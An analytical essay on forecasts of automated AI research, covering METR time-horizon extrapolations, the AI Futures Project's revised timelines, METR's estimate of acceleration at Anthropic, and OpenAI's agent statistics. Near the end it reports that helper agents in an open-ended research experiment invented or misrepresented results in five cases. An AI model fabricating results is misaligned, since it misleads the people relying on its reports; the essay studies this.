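log₂(167 / 12) = 3.8

At four months per doubling, this takes 15 months, until May 2027. At 6.8 months per doubling, close to the long-run rate, it takes 26 months, until spring 2028.

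A month may be too low a target, since some research projects last a year. A working year is about 2,000 hours, or 7.4 doublings from 12 hours. The forecaster may also want a system that succeeds more than half the time. Mythos Preview had the best 80% horizon in METR's results, at 3.1 hours, which is 5.8 doublings short of a working month.

| Target | Doublings needed | Doubling every 3 months | Every 4 months | Every 6.8 months |
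|---|---|---|---|---|
| One month, 50% success | 3.8 | January 2027 | May 2027 | Spring 2028 |
| One year, 50% success | 7.4 | December 2027 | Mid-2028 | Spring 2030 |
| One month, 80% success | 5.8 | August 2027 | February 2028 | Mid-2029 |

(The last row counts from March 2026, the others from February.)

The dates range from January 2027 to spring 2030, although they all come from the same published measurements. The slower doubling time adds 11 months to the May 2027 date, the 80% standard adds nine, and the longer target adds 14. The uncertainty about Opus 4.6 matters less than its wide interval suggests. A true value of 5.3 hours would delay the May 2027 date by five months, because 5.3 hours is little more than one doubling below 12 hours. A value of 66 hours would bring the date forward by ten months, to July 2026.

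The choice of target therefore moves the date most, at least over these ranges. A longer target also makes the growth rate matter more. The slower rate delays the date by 11 months if the target is a month-long task, and by 21 months if it is a year-long task. But the target is the assumption with the least evidence behind it. METR can measure how long a task an AI system can do, but nobody has shown how long a task it would have to do before human researchers had nothing left to contribute. A month might be enough if researchers could divide every large project into month-long pieces, but someone would still have to do the dividing, which could be the hardest part of the job.

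Each row also assumes that the doubling time stays constant. METR compared different curves for the trend across models released between 2019 and March 2025. An exponential, which has a constant doubling time, fitted much better than a straight line or a hyperbola (a curve that rises to infinity at a particular date), and METR found no sign of a slowdown. This supports the exponential as a description of those six years, but the trend could still change once AI systems begin to do the research that drives it.

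### The AI Futures Project's model

The AI Futures Project built its model to represent that change by simulating an AI company whose systems speed up their own improvement. The main inputs are projections of the company's human workforce and its computing power, which it divides between training models and running experiments.

In each period of the simulation, the number of experiments the company can run depends on its coding labour, which humans and AIs both supply, and its computing power for experiments. Adding coders helps less and less unless computing power also grows. Research taste determines how much the company learns from each experiment, and what it learns makes its algorithms more efficient. These gains become harder to find as the easier ones run out.

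Better algorithms and more training compute both raise effective compute, a combined measure that METR also used in its 2025 survey. Higher effective compute makes the AI systems better at coding and improves their research taste, and both feed into the next period's research.

The model uses time horizons in the first half of this process. The forecaster chooses the horizon that an automated coder would need, then uses the past relation between horizons and effective compute to work out how much effective compute that requires. Getting from there to a superhuman AI researcher also requires the systems' taste to catch up.

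How long that takes depends on how quickly taste improves and how much the automated coder speeds up progress. For example, if the remaining improvement would take two years at the old pace and the automated coder doubles that pace, it takes one year. It takes less time if the pace keeps rising, and more if the company lacks the chips to test what its new coders can build.

Suppose the next doubling of the time horizon takes four months, and through this feedback every doubling makes research 10% faster. The second doubling then takes 3.6 months, the third 3.3, and so on. AI reaches a one-month horizon after 13 months, instead of 15 without the speedup, and a one-year horizon after 22 months instead of nearly 30. The doubling times shrink so quickly that infinitely many doublings would fit into 44 months, giving an infinite time horizon in October 2029.

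An infinite horizon would mean that the system's success rate never fell below 50%, however long the task. This might be true of a system with all the skills of the people who do such tasks. Growth could also speed up for reasons unrelated to feedback. Going from one-month to two-month tasks may require fewer new skills than going from one-minute to two-minute tasks did, which would make later doublings easier.

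The model has a parameter for how much harder or easier each doubling is than the one before. In the first version, reasonable-looking changes to that parameter could move the arrival of an automated coder from 2028 to 2049. It is hard to estimate from past horizons, since METR's data up to March 2025 favoured a constant doubling time and the later values are too noisy to settle the matter. Forecasters therefore set one of the model's most important assumptions largely by judgement, but the model makes its assumptions explicit, so others can change them and see how the date moves.

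### From AI 2027 to November 2026

Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, was known for forecasting before he published AI 2027. In 2021 he wrote a scenario of the next five years, and Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* called it a basically reasonable, if somewhat garbled, history of what then happened. Scott Alexander, who writes that blog, also helped write AI 2027, so this assessment is not independent. The project has revised its dates repeatedly since publishing AI 2027.

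| When | What changed |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | *AI 2027* describes superintelligence by the end of 2027. Kokotajlo's own median for AGI is 2028. |
| December 2025 | A new model moves the median for full automation of coding three to five years later. |
| April 2026 | Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder moves from late 2029 to mid-2028. Eli Lifland's moves by a similar amount. |
| August 2026 | The dates move slightly earlier. |
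| November 2026 | The forecasters expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. Lifland's previous median was about 2030. |

The December change received wide press coverage. The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* reported that the group had delayed its "doom timeline" and gave 2034 as the new date for superintelligence. Kokotajlo wrote that events seemed to be moving somewhat more slowly than in the scenario, and that his prediction was now around 2030. He added that the group's dates had already been later than 2027 when it published the scenario.

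The AI Futures Project attributed most of the shift in its dates to better modelling of how AI systems automate research, rather than to the slower pace. In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) said the news reports contained substantial errors. Part of the confusion came from the project's own website, which had run the model with Lifland's assumptions by default. The project changed the default to Kokotajlo's assumptions.

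By April 2026 the evidence had changed, and AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved its forecast date for the automated coder more than a year earlier. Other forecasters had been surprised too. On 14 January, when the best measured 50% horizon was about five hours, Ajeya Cotra predicted that it would reach 24 hours by the end of 2026, with an 80% chance that it would be below about 40 hours. Within weeks METR measured Opus 4.6 at 12 hours. By March Cotra, who now works at METR, considered her forecast much too conservative, though she did not take the 12-hour figure literally.

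The August update changed the method more than the dates. The project added evidence on uplift and AI companies' revenue, so its forecasts relied less on time horizons. This was sensible because METR's tasks could no longer measure the best models well.

The largest revision came in November, after METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice the historical rate, mostly because of AI. The forecasters called METR's report their biggest source of evidence. Their estimates of the chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028 ranged from 35% to 65%. Kokotajlo, who eleven months earlier had judged progress to be slower than in the scenario, now calculated that AI's speedup of research was five months ahead of it.

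Frequent revision is not a fault in itself, because a forecaster who learned in November that progress had doubled in speed should have changed their forecast. thezvi complains instead that people should have moved their dates months earlier, when the companies first reported how fast they were progressing.

The December revision is harder to excuse. Little had happened to justify moving the date by three to five years, so either the April 2025 model or its replacement must have contained an error of at least that size. A modelling assumption would have badly misled anyone who treated the earlier forecast as precise, and better evidence about AI systems would not have corrected it.

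The November revision shows how much a forecast date can depend on an uncertain estimate of the speed-up. METR said it would not be surprised if the true speed-up at Anthropic was as low as 1.3 or as high as 3. If a superhuman AI researcher was four years away at the old pace, it would be about three years away at 1.3 times that pace, two years at twice the pace, and 16 months at three times. These figures assume that the pace stops rising. Further acceleration would widen the relative differences between them.

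Lifland's median and the project's median for coding have each moved by about three years or more, in opposite directions, within twelve months. A date from this method therefore seems to need a margin of at least three years. The forecast is now 2027, so nearly all of that margin falls after that date.

### What the tasks leave out

A more basic objection is that METR's tasks are too tidy to represent research. METR's first paper rated tasks from 0 to 16 for "messiness", the complications that real work has and tests usually lack. The average was 3.2, and no task scored above 8. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* contrasts this with METR's estimate that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. The month-long tasks in an extrapolation are therefore tidy software problems, and no company has many tidy problems that long.

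Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, adds that none of the tasks involve working with other agents and few require using a limited resource sparingly. AI researchers have to do both because they compete with colleagues for chips. Witkin concludes that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace knowledge workers.

METR accepts much of the criticism. It found that AI agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their performance dropped substantially when people judged the work as a whole instead of running automatic tests. It also compares its time horizons to the time a new employee or freelancer would need, since they have to learn the context before starting. Someone who already knows the project would finish sooner, so a two-hour task in METR's set may correspond to much less than two hours of an experienced researcher's work.

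These points affect the level of the trend more than its slope. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the method to other kinds of task, including self-driving and operating a computer, and found similar exponential growth from very different starting points. If AI systems are worse at messy work but improve at the same rate, messiness delays the predicted date by a fixed amount. For example, if their time horizon on messy work is one-eighth as long, the delay is three doublings, or a year if each doubling takes four months. Witkin's conclusion is too strong if that pattern holds for research, though METR's comparison did not include anything as open-ended as choosing a research direction.

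He also objects that METR timed a small and biased sample of people. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested how much such errors matter. The original analysis treats each human time as exact and ignores people who tried a task and failed. Counting the failures raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. But no variation changed the doubling time by 10% or more.

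A factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, so it moves a date by about five months at the faster rate. The complaint about the sample is fair but makes little difference to a forecast, unless METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people. In that case, their times would understate how hard those tasks are, and the doubling time could also be wrong. ErnestScribbler lacked the data to check this.

The weakest part of the extrapolation is the step from long tasks to research ability. METR tested that step more directly in July 2026, using a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Volunteers had already cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes how METR compared what further speedups cost when people and AI agents did the work. People needed about 16 hours, or roughly $2,500, for each 1% gain in speed, much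 of it spent on ideas that failed.

Six AI models tried to improve on a recent contest record, each with up to $10,000 per run. GPT-5.5 gained about 1% and Opus 4.8 about 1.5%, while GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 made no real progress. METR calculated that an agent stops being better value than a person at a budget of at most $3,300, which would pay for about 22 hours of human work. That is not far from the models' time horizons. Spending the full $10,000 on people would have produced a gain of about 4%, more than twice what the best agent achieved. The agents were competitive on a small budget but had trouble turning a larger one into better ideas. METR stresses that its estimate of the human cost is very uncertain, and the results of one contest cannot represent the whole profession.

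The November tests of judgement support the same conclusion. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, which is part of its own staff's research, and the staff considered none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Companies have trained AI systems most effectively on tasks with answers a computer can check, so the systems may not improve as quickly on other tasks.

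Ordinary office work shows a similar gap. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks from the work of Epoch AI's staff. None met the institute's standard for an employee, including the two that scored highest on its capabilities index.

### Naam's comparison with company data

The writer Ramez Naam argues in *The Real World vs the Graphs* that time horizons for real research are far shorter than the curves imply and are growing more slowly. He calculated an 80% time horizon of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google, using figures the companies released in autumn 2026 on how often agents complete their researchers' actual tasks. The OpenAI figure already includes an upward correction for ambiguous or impossible tasks.

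Naam estimated the corresponding benchmark horizons from Epoch AI's capabilities index. Among the models METR had tested, the 80% horizon doubled with each rise of about five points on the index. His estimates were roughly nine hours for OpenAI and six hours for Google, which are 33 and 41 times their real figures. He estimates that the original AI 2027 scenario was too high by a factor of more than 100.

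Some of this gap comes from the units, because METR's times are for skilled people who are new to the problem. Naam acknowledges that a specialist in the field might be up to ten times faster. If the full tenfold difference applies, the unexplained gap shrinks to a factor of three or four, which untidy tasks could easily account for. Naam credits METR and AI 2027 with having expected a gap. But a company deciding whether it still needs its researchers will compare AI with those specialists, so his figures are closer to the comparison it needs.

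A gap of this size would delay full automation but would not rule it out within a few years. Starting from 16 minutes in October 2026, the 80% horizon would have to double 9.3 times to reach one working month. At four months per doubling, it would get there in November 2029, less than two years later than the benchmark extrapolation gives. At 6.8 months per doubling, it would get there in early 2032.

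The growth rate matters more, and Naam argues that it has also fallen short. He finds that OpenAI's actual 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend or AI 2027 would predict. If it doubled only once a year, it would not reach a month until 2036.

That result may depend on the success rate he chose. OpenAI estimates that between March and October its agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. A logistic curve through each month's two figures puts the 50% horizon at a little under an hour in March and a little over two hours in October, which means it doubled every five months. On the same curves, the 80% horizon hardly grew, from about 13 minutes to 17.

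The curve is fitted to only two points, and the 80% values lie far outside the range of task lengths used to fit it. Still, the calculation suggests how both sides could be right about the same company. Its agents may be completing long tasks much more often while remaining unreliable on short ones. The 50% horizon is probably more relevant if people will check the agents' work. Under full automation nobody checks it, so Naam's choice of 80% is more relevant and may even be too lenient.

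Naam's comparison is a strong reason to distrust any date derived directly from benchmark horizons. It is a weaker objection to the AI Futures Project's November forecast, which draws mainly on METR's estimate of how much faster Anthropic is improving its models. AI systems could speed up research that much while still failing at many of the tasks in Naam's data, provided that people can catch the failures without too much effort.

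## What do measurements inside AI companies show?

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled compared with the period between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate, which moved many forecasts in November 2026, was based on an unusually close look at one company. Two weeks later, OpenAI released its own figures. Its agents were completing far more research tasks than in the spring, but its models were improving only slightly faster than the industry's recent trend.

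### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's staff worked with Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the effort at about two and a half full-time people. METR's list of what it saw includes benchmark scores for unreleased models, training compute, headcount, spending on AI agents, staff surveys and about 15 interviews (quoted at length in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) points out that METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models, so it analysed Anthropic's records rather than running its own tests.

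The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before.

News reports attached several different ranges to this result. They describe different kinds of uncertainty:

| Acceleration | Where the figure comes from |
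|---|---|
| 1.9 times | METR's main analysis of the index |
| 1.5 to 2.8 | Its 95% confidence interval, which allows only for error in each model's score |
| 1.1 to 2.9 | The same analysis with other assumptions about how difficult the benchmark tasks are |
| 1.7 | Anthropic's earlier estimate, without the newest unreleased models |
| 1.4 | METR's result when it includes other developers' models |
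| About 2; 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising | METR's overall judgement, from all its evidence |

The range of 1.1 to 2.9 is a more informative measure of the uncertainty than the 95% interval, because Brinsa reports that most of the alternative assumptions behind the range fitted the data about equally well. The index alone is therefore consistent with an acceleration of only 10%. METR's overall judgement of about 2 also draws on non-public evidence, and not everyone on its team agreed with that judgement.

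The scores of Anthropic's unreleased models affect the size of the estimate and also make a lasting change in the rate of progress look more likely. Earlier results were also consistent with one large jump at Mythos Preview, followed by progress at the old rate. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three of the unreleased models, called Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which finished training between July and October. Since these models had no release date, METR placed them on the timeline by the day most employees could start using them.

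METR's conclusion covers only "well-specified tasks", which have a clear goal and a result that someone can grade. Infobae reports that METR said the index might overstate the improvement for this reason, and because Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. The index might also understate the acceleration if AI systems take over more research tasks and speed up progress further.

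### Where the 80% comes from

METR could not observe how Anthropic would have progressed that year without AI, so it considered other explanations for the faster progress. It was confident that training compute had not begun to grow faster. Better data, more chips for experiments and more researchers remained possible explanations besides AI. One of the people METR interviewed thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. Another said colleagues used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, but with AI they tried far more of them.

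METR judged that causes other than AI probably played a large part in the acceleration in late 2025, and that AI accounted for roughly 80% of it by October 2026, a subjective estimate with substantial uncertainty. Anthropic's staff had no consensus on the share. According to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, hugobowne's unofficial summary of the company's report on Mythos Preview, Anthropic had credited advances by human researchers when the index first began to rise faster. That fits METR's view that AI's contribution grew during 2026, though the two groups may also have read similar data differently.

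If the pace doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI alone would have raised the pace to 1.8 times its old level. If the pace had instead risen to 1.3 times its old level, AI alone would have raised it to 1.24 times, and if it had tripled, to 2.6 times. This calculation assumes that each cause adds to the pace independently, which may not be true. The imaginary team, for example, sped up only once it had both AI and more chips. Similarly, new researchers who each direct several agents could add much more than either the researchers or the agents would alone.

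The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano found that higher spending and other inputs appeared to explain much of the acceleration, Naam reports. This explanation overlaps with METR's, because an economist could count the use of AI agents as extra spending, while METR would count it as AI's contribution. In October, OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day at list prices, which would come to $600,000 over 250 working days. Imas and Garicano leave open how much of the gain came from AI, so their result is a reason to doubt the 80% but doesn't support any other figure.

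### Twelve times as productive

Anthropic's employees gave far higher estimates of AI's benefits. In informal Slack polls, they voted with emoji on how much faster the most capable internal model made them at their work. The average answer in October was about 12 times, compared with about half that for Mythos 5 in a similar poll a few months earlier.

METR treated these polls as very weak evidence, because people answered with little effort and because one person's productivity is not the same as the company's. The second reason would apply even if every answer were accurate. Suppose that producing an improvement used to take 55% work by people and 45% waiting for training runs, and that the waiting time stays the same. If people work 6 times faster, the company progresses 1.85 times as fast. If they work 12 times faster, it progresses about twice as fast. In this example, doubling everyone's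 productivity from 6 to 12 times the original level speeds the company up by only 9%.

In its review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR had already objected to a staff survey because of its small sample, its coarse questions and the way it framed them. METR says of its own survey that people struggle to answer complex quantitative questions accurately.

An experiment can measure the effect of AI tools without relying on people's impressions. In one that METR ran in early 2025, experienced open-source developers took about 20% longer to complete tasks with AI tools than without them. The tools have improved greatly since then, but the result shows that people may willingly use a tool that slows them down.

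METR tried to repeat the experiment from August 2025 with newer tools and more developers. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) explains why they no longer trusted the results. More developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI, so the experiment probably lost people who benefit most from it and underestimated the productivity gain. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which changed who volunteered. And it could not reliably measure how long a task took when a developer was running several agents at once. Researchers who direct many agents all day are therefore now among the hardest to study this way, although their productivity matters most for this question.

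Counting code is also an imperfect way to measure productivity. Anthropic reported that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but warned that this almost certainly overstated the productivity gain. The polls that year gave a factor of 12, while the models' rate of improvement, the only one of the three figures that measures acceleration, about doubled.

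### What the redactions hide

In return for access, METR agreed that Anthropic could remove any non-public information from its report. METR could disclose that Anthropic had removed material and whether a conclusion depended on it. METR submitted about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative. The redacted material includes METR's analysis of bottlenecks, the shortages or technical limits that might stop progress from speeding up further.

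Readers can see METR's conclusions and its analysis of the index, but they cannot check how it weighed AI against the other causes. Outside experts cannot examine the same records either, and they might interpret them differently, since METR says that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. thezvi thinks METR is implying that the full case for acceleration is stronger than the published one. It may be, but METR and Anthropic's researchers were themselves unsure how to combine the evidence, and another reader could conclude from it that the effect is smaller.

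Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) prints in full. He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but said publishing the causes of the speed-up would hurt Anthropic commercially and show other companies how to go faster, which would increase the risks METR is worried about. This is a reasonable argument for withholding training methods. It's less convincing for withholding evidence such as staff surveys, although outsiders can't tell how much of that Anthropic removed.

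Anthropic also had an interest in the result. It was preparing to sell shares to the public, and rapid progress appeals to investors. In September its chief executive had called for the industry to slow down, and evidence of acceleration supports that call. METR kept sole control of its methods and conclusions. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* explains that METR lives on donations and takes no payment from AI companies, though they give it free use of their models.

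In August, Anthropic's published risk report described the speed-up from AI as significant but short of a doubling. It left out the central estimate given in the private version, which Brinsa writes was just below 2. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. The distinction mattered because the company's safety policy attaches consequences to a large acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed an early-warning threshold by mid-July.

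### The share of research that Claude leads

Anthropic also publishes a measure of AI use rather than speed. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, it estimated that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research, up from less than 1% in February. "Leads" means that Claude does the work under human supervision. That level of automation seems close to a 4 out of 5 on Epoch AI's scale.

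Anthropic acknowledges that Claude models also made the ratings. A model can rate thousands of pieces of work cheaply, but it might overrate its own contribution or miss a person's contribution in an unrecorded conversation. If Anthropic later replaces the rater with a newer model, the share could change for that reason alone. Comparing the model's ratings with independent human ratings of a sample of the work would show how serious these errors are.

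A rising share also doesn't have to mean that people lead less research. Suppose that in February people led 99 projects and Claude led one. If people still led 99 in August but Claude led 35, its share would have risen from 1% to 26% without it taking over any of their projects. The extra projects might be ones that nobody would have bothered to do before. How much this affects the index depends on how it weights large and small pieces of work.

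A straight line through the two published figures reaches 50% in February 2027 and 100% a year later. thezvi quotes a similar extrapolation by Benjamin Todd, the founder of 80,000 Hours, who concluded that Claude would lead Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and that nearly full automation was plausible by the end of that year. Two points six months apart are a poor basis for such a line, and the last few per cent may be far harder to reach than the first 26. Even at 100%, people would still be supervising, so the index could reach its maximum before full automation.

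METR's findings suggest that AI was still a long way from this in October. Staff described only early signs of AI working independently, in some parts of model training. McCandlish said that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to training on its own.

### OpenAI's figures

OpenAI's November report contains more detail about what agents can do alone. OpenAI counts only work that the agents completed without help, and by that standard their success rate on tasks of two to four hours had doubled since March, to 46%. The rates differed greatly between types of task:

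| Task | Completed without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and testing models | 29% |
| Writing code for the systems that run finished models | 25% |

(The second and fourth figures appear in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a summary on the Russian site ixbt.com.)

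The agents completed 69% of communication tasks, 58% of analysis tasks and 43% of tasks that involved building research infrastructure, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*. Some of the lowest rates are for engineering, which doesn't fit the simple picture that AI masters engineering first. Task length may explain part of the pattern, because checking on a training run is usually a much smaller job than writing the software that serves a model to millions of users.

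OpenAI warns that some of the improvement since March may come from changes in which tasks researchers delegate. The effect could be large. At the table's rates, agents given only code for running finished models would complete 25% of their tasks. If the team then switched 39% of the tasks to monitoring training runs, the same agents would average 46%. The success rate could also understate the improvement, because people may delegate harder work as they come to trust their agents.

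The researchers use agents much more than before. The median researcher's daily usage rose from about $600 in mid-August to $2,400 in October, and the top tenth used at least $23,000 worth a day. Agents worked the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour days for each researcher every calendar day, 11 times as much as in May. By mid-October, more than a tenth of the researchers had run 16 or more agents at once.

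More agent time doesn't prove that research is going faster. Similarly, OpenAI's September report noted that a rising line count need not mean progress, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents*. The number of experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) adds that researchers also had more computing power by then. More persuasive evidence is that researchers posted fewer questions on an internal help channel and one team ended its staffed support sessions, so agents seem to have replaced some human work.

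OpenAI also asked 101 research staff what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answers were 40% of the team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30% of its computing power. These answers are still self-reported and hypothetical, but respondents had to compare AI with something whose value they know instead of naming a multiple. If a team's output is proportional to its size, people who would accept losing 40% of their colleagues believe that agents make the rest at least 1.67 times as productive. If each additional person adds less than the one before, the implied gain is smaller. Either way, the result is much closer to METR's doubling than to Anthropic's factor of 12.

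### Who had the ideas?

The survey and the success rates mostly concern carrying out research. OpenAI also asked its staff where the main ideas behind two recent models had come from. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026) describes their answers. One of the models was GPT-6 Astra, released in September. The researchers responsible for its pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, credited every central idea to people and said AI models had only helped to implement them.

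Pretraining researchers said they developed some of the ideas for GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One credited Codex with key insights. Another said the main idea was his own but started working well only after Codex suggested a change. The researchers who worked on later training and on safety monitoring credited people with every idea they named for either model.

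This is a small change based on a few people's memories, and it is hard to say who had an idea that came out of a long conversation. But it is some of the most relevant evidence available, because a system could complete most research tasks without choosing or improving ideas. In September OpenAI found that agents rarely did high-level planning. In November its staff still thought they were better than AI at recognising promising directions and judging the quality of code, data and writing. One pretraining researcher agreed but had no confidence that this advantage would last.

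### Why the companies' figures differ

OpenAI tracks its progress with an internal version of Epoch AI's index. This version has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, while Epoch AI estimates that its own index has risen by 14 points a year since late 2024. The ratio of the two rates is 1.17, far below METR's ratio of 1.9 for Anthropic. This difference needs explaining because the two companies have similar agents and ambitions.

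Unreleased models explain little of it. They raised the Anthropic estimate from 1.7 to 1.9, and 1.7 is still much higher than OpenAI's figure.

The baselines matter much more. METR compared Anthropic with its own past, whereas the OpenAI figure compares OpenAI's recent models with the best models from the whole industry. Naam argues that much of Anthropic's acceleration came from catching up after a slow start. If Anthropic's score had been rising by 10 points a year while the industry's rose by 14, a 1.9-fold acceleration would take Anthropic to 19 points a year. That is only modestly faster than OpenAI's 16.4, which is 1.17 times the industry's rate. If Anthropic had started at 14, the same acceleration would take it to nearly 27. The ratios of 1.9 and 1.17 therefore don't show which company is now improving faster, or by how much.

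Progress was also fast during OpenAI's comparison period. Epoch AI found that progress sped up on most of its measures around the time companies introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. A baseline starting in late 2024 includes that faster growth from the beginning, so later progress has to be even faster to register as an acceleration.

METR's figure is 1.4 when other developers' models are included, which supports the argument about baselines. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) lists this result among the study's main limitations. According to Bot Mutiny, METR gave two possible explanations for it. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, in which case 1.9 exaggerates the change. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, in which case the comparison with them could be misleading.

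The choice of benchmarks could explain some of the remaining difference. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd could not get a clear explanation of why Anthropic's index and Epoch AI's diverge, but his best guess was that Anthropic's contains more coding and agent tasks, while mathematics has more influence on the top scores in Epoch AI's. If models are improving faster at coding than at mathematics, the same models would show more acceleration on Anthropic's index. Epoch AI found no acceleration on one test that gives a model only five attempts to submit working code, without outside tools. Todd would watch Anthropic's index most closely because coding skills matter more for a feedback loop. That is a good reason, but a company could also accelerate on coding tests by concentrating its training on them.

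Anthropic may still have really pulled ahead. More of its acceleration could come from AI, or it could have found better methods that it is keeping secret. But OpenAI has published another measure, perplexity, that points to faster progress at OpenAI too. Perplexity shows how well a model predicts unfamiliar text, and OpenAI proposed it as a way to compare models after pretraining alone. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi notes that perplexity differed little between GPT-4 in 2023 and GPT-5.2 almost three years later. It then improved sharply between GPT-5.2 and GPT-6.2, and an unreleased model has improved on it further. However, perplexity leaves out everything a model learns after pretraining, and that later training produced most of OpenAI's progress before 2026. OpenAI also had little text to test on, and the researcher Toby Ord worries that the shape of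 the curve is an artefact of measurement.

The evidence that the two companies really differ is therefore weak. METR's estimate falls to 1.4 once it includes other developers, and the gap between 1.4 and 1.17 is small compared with the effect of changing an assumption about task difficulty. The published data fit an acceleration of 1.2 to 1.4 times at both companies about as well as they fit a doubling at one and very little acceleration at the other.

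Anthropic could narrow this range by publishing the scores behind its index and showing how the result changes with the baseline. On 5 November, McCandlish promised that the company would publish a report in the coming weeks with its own analysis of its pace. Naam compared the companies later that month and wrote that Anthropic had still not released data as detailed as OpenAI's.

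## What could prevent or delay full automation?

TechRadar reported that OpenAI's agents are much better at some research tasks than at others. Ordinary improvement should eventually automate the remaining work if it is a harder version of what AI systems already do. But if it is a different kind of work, progress could stall while people still choose the ideas. Shortages of chips, data or time, or a decision to slow down, could also hold research back.

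These obstacles cast doubt on different predictions. Poor judgement in AI systems could keep human researchers in their jobs for decades. Even if AI systems did all of the research, a shortage of chips could keep it from going much faster.

### Two unpublished papers

Most tests of research ability give an agent a score to improve, such as the speed of a training run. The agent can try thousands of changes and keep the ones that help. Much research has no such score, so some developers have tested their systems by submitting AI-written papers to conferences. But conference reviewing is inconsistent. When NeurIPS sent the same papers to two committees, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. A developer can also submit many papers and announce only the one that was accepted.

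In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave an AI agent the central question of each of two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS but not yet made public, so the agents could not look up the answers. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables starts receiving data unlike the kind it can handle. Researchers who had written the original papers, and had already spent months on the same questions, then graded the agents' papers as if reviewing for a conference.

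Both agents used Claude Opus 4.8. Each had six days, including a 24-hour extension from the team, with $3,000 to spend on running the model and separate credit for renting chips. They could search the web, start helper agents, ask AI reviewers for criticism, and check their remaining time and money at any point. The team also fixed a software bug and asked for a more readable draft, but did not help with the research.

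The agents handled the engineering well. They reviewed the literature, repaired faults on rented machines, and ran hundreds of experiments, although nine of the 11 colleagues who predicted how this part would go had expected them to get stuck on errors they could not resolve. The graders also found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early ideas.

The agents went wrong when those hypotheses failed. The one working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Within 14 hours, the other had rejected six approaches to building a detector on the basis of weak tests. With more than 100 hours left, it decided to write a paper arguing that no such detector could exist. Viet Nguyen, who graded the paper, called it "a huge leap" to draw this conclusion from a few failed attempts.

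The AI reviewers noticed many of the faults that the human graders later found, and the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds. Instead of starting over, as they needed to, the agents added caveats and narrowed their claims. Both finished with more than half of the $3,000 unspent, and both papers exceeded the conference's page limit. The graders gave the personas paper 2 out of 6, a "reject", and the detector paper 1, a "strong reject".

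Dishonesty was not the problem. The team's own summary, *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, reports that they spent more than a hundred hours analysing the logs and found five cases in which a helper agent had invented or misrepresented results. The main agent caught all five before the final draft.

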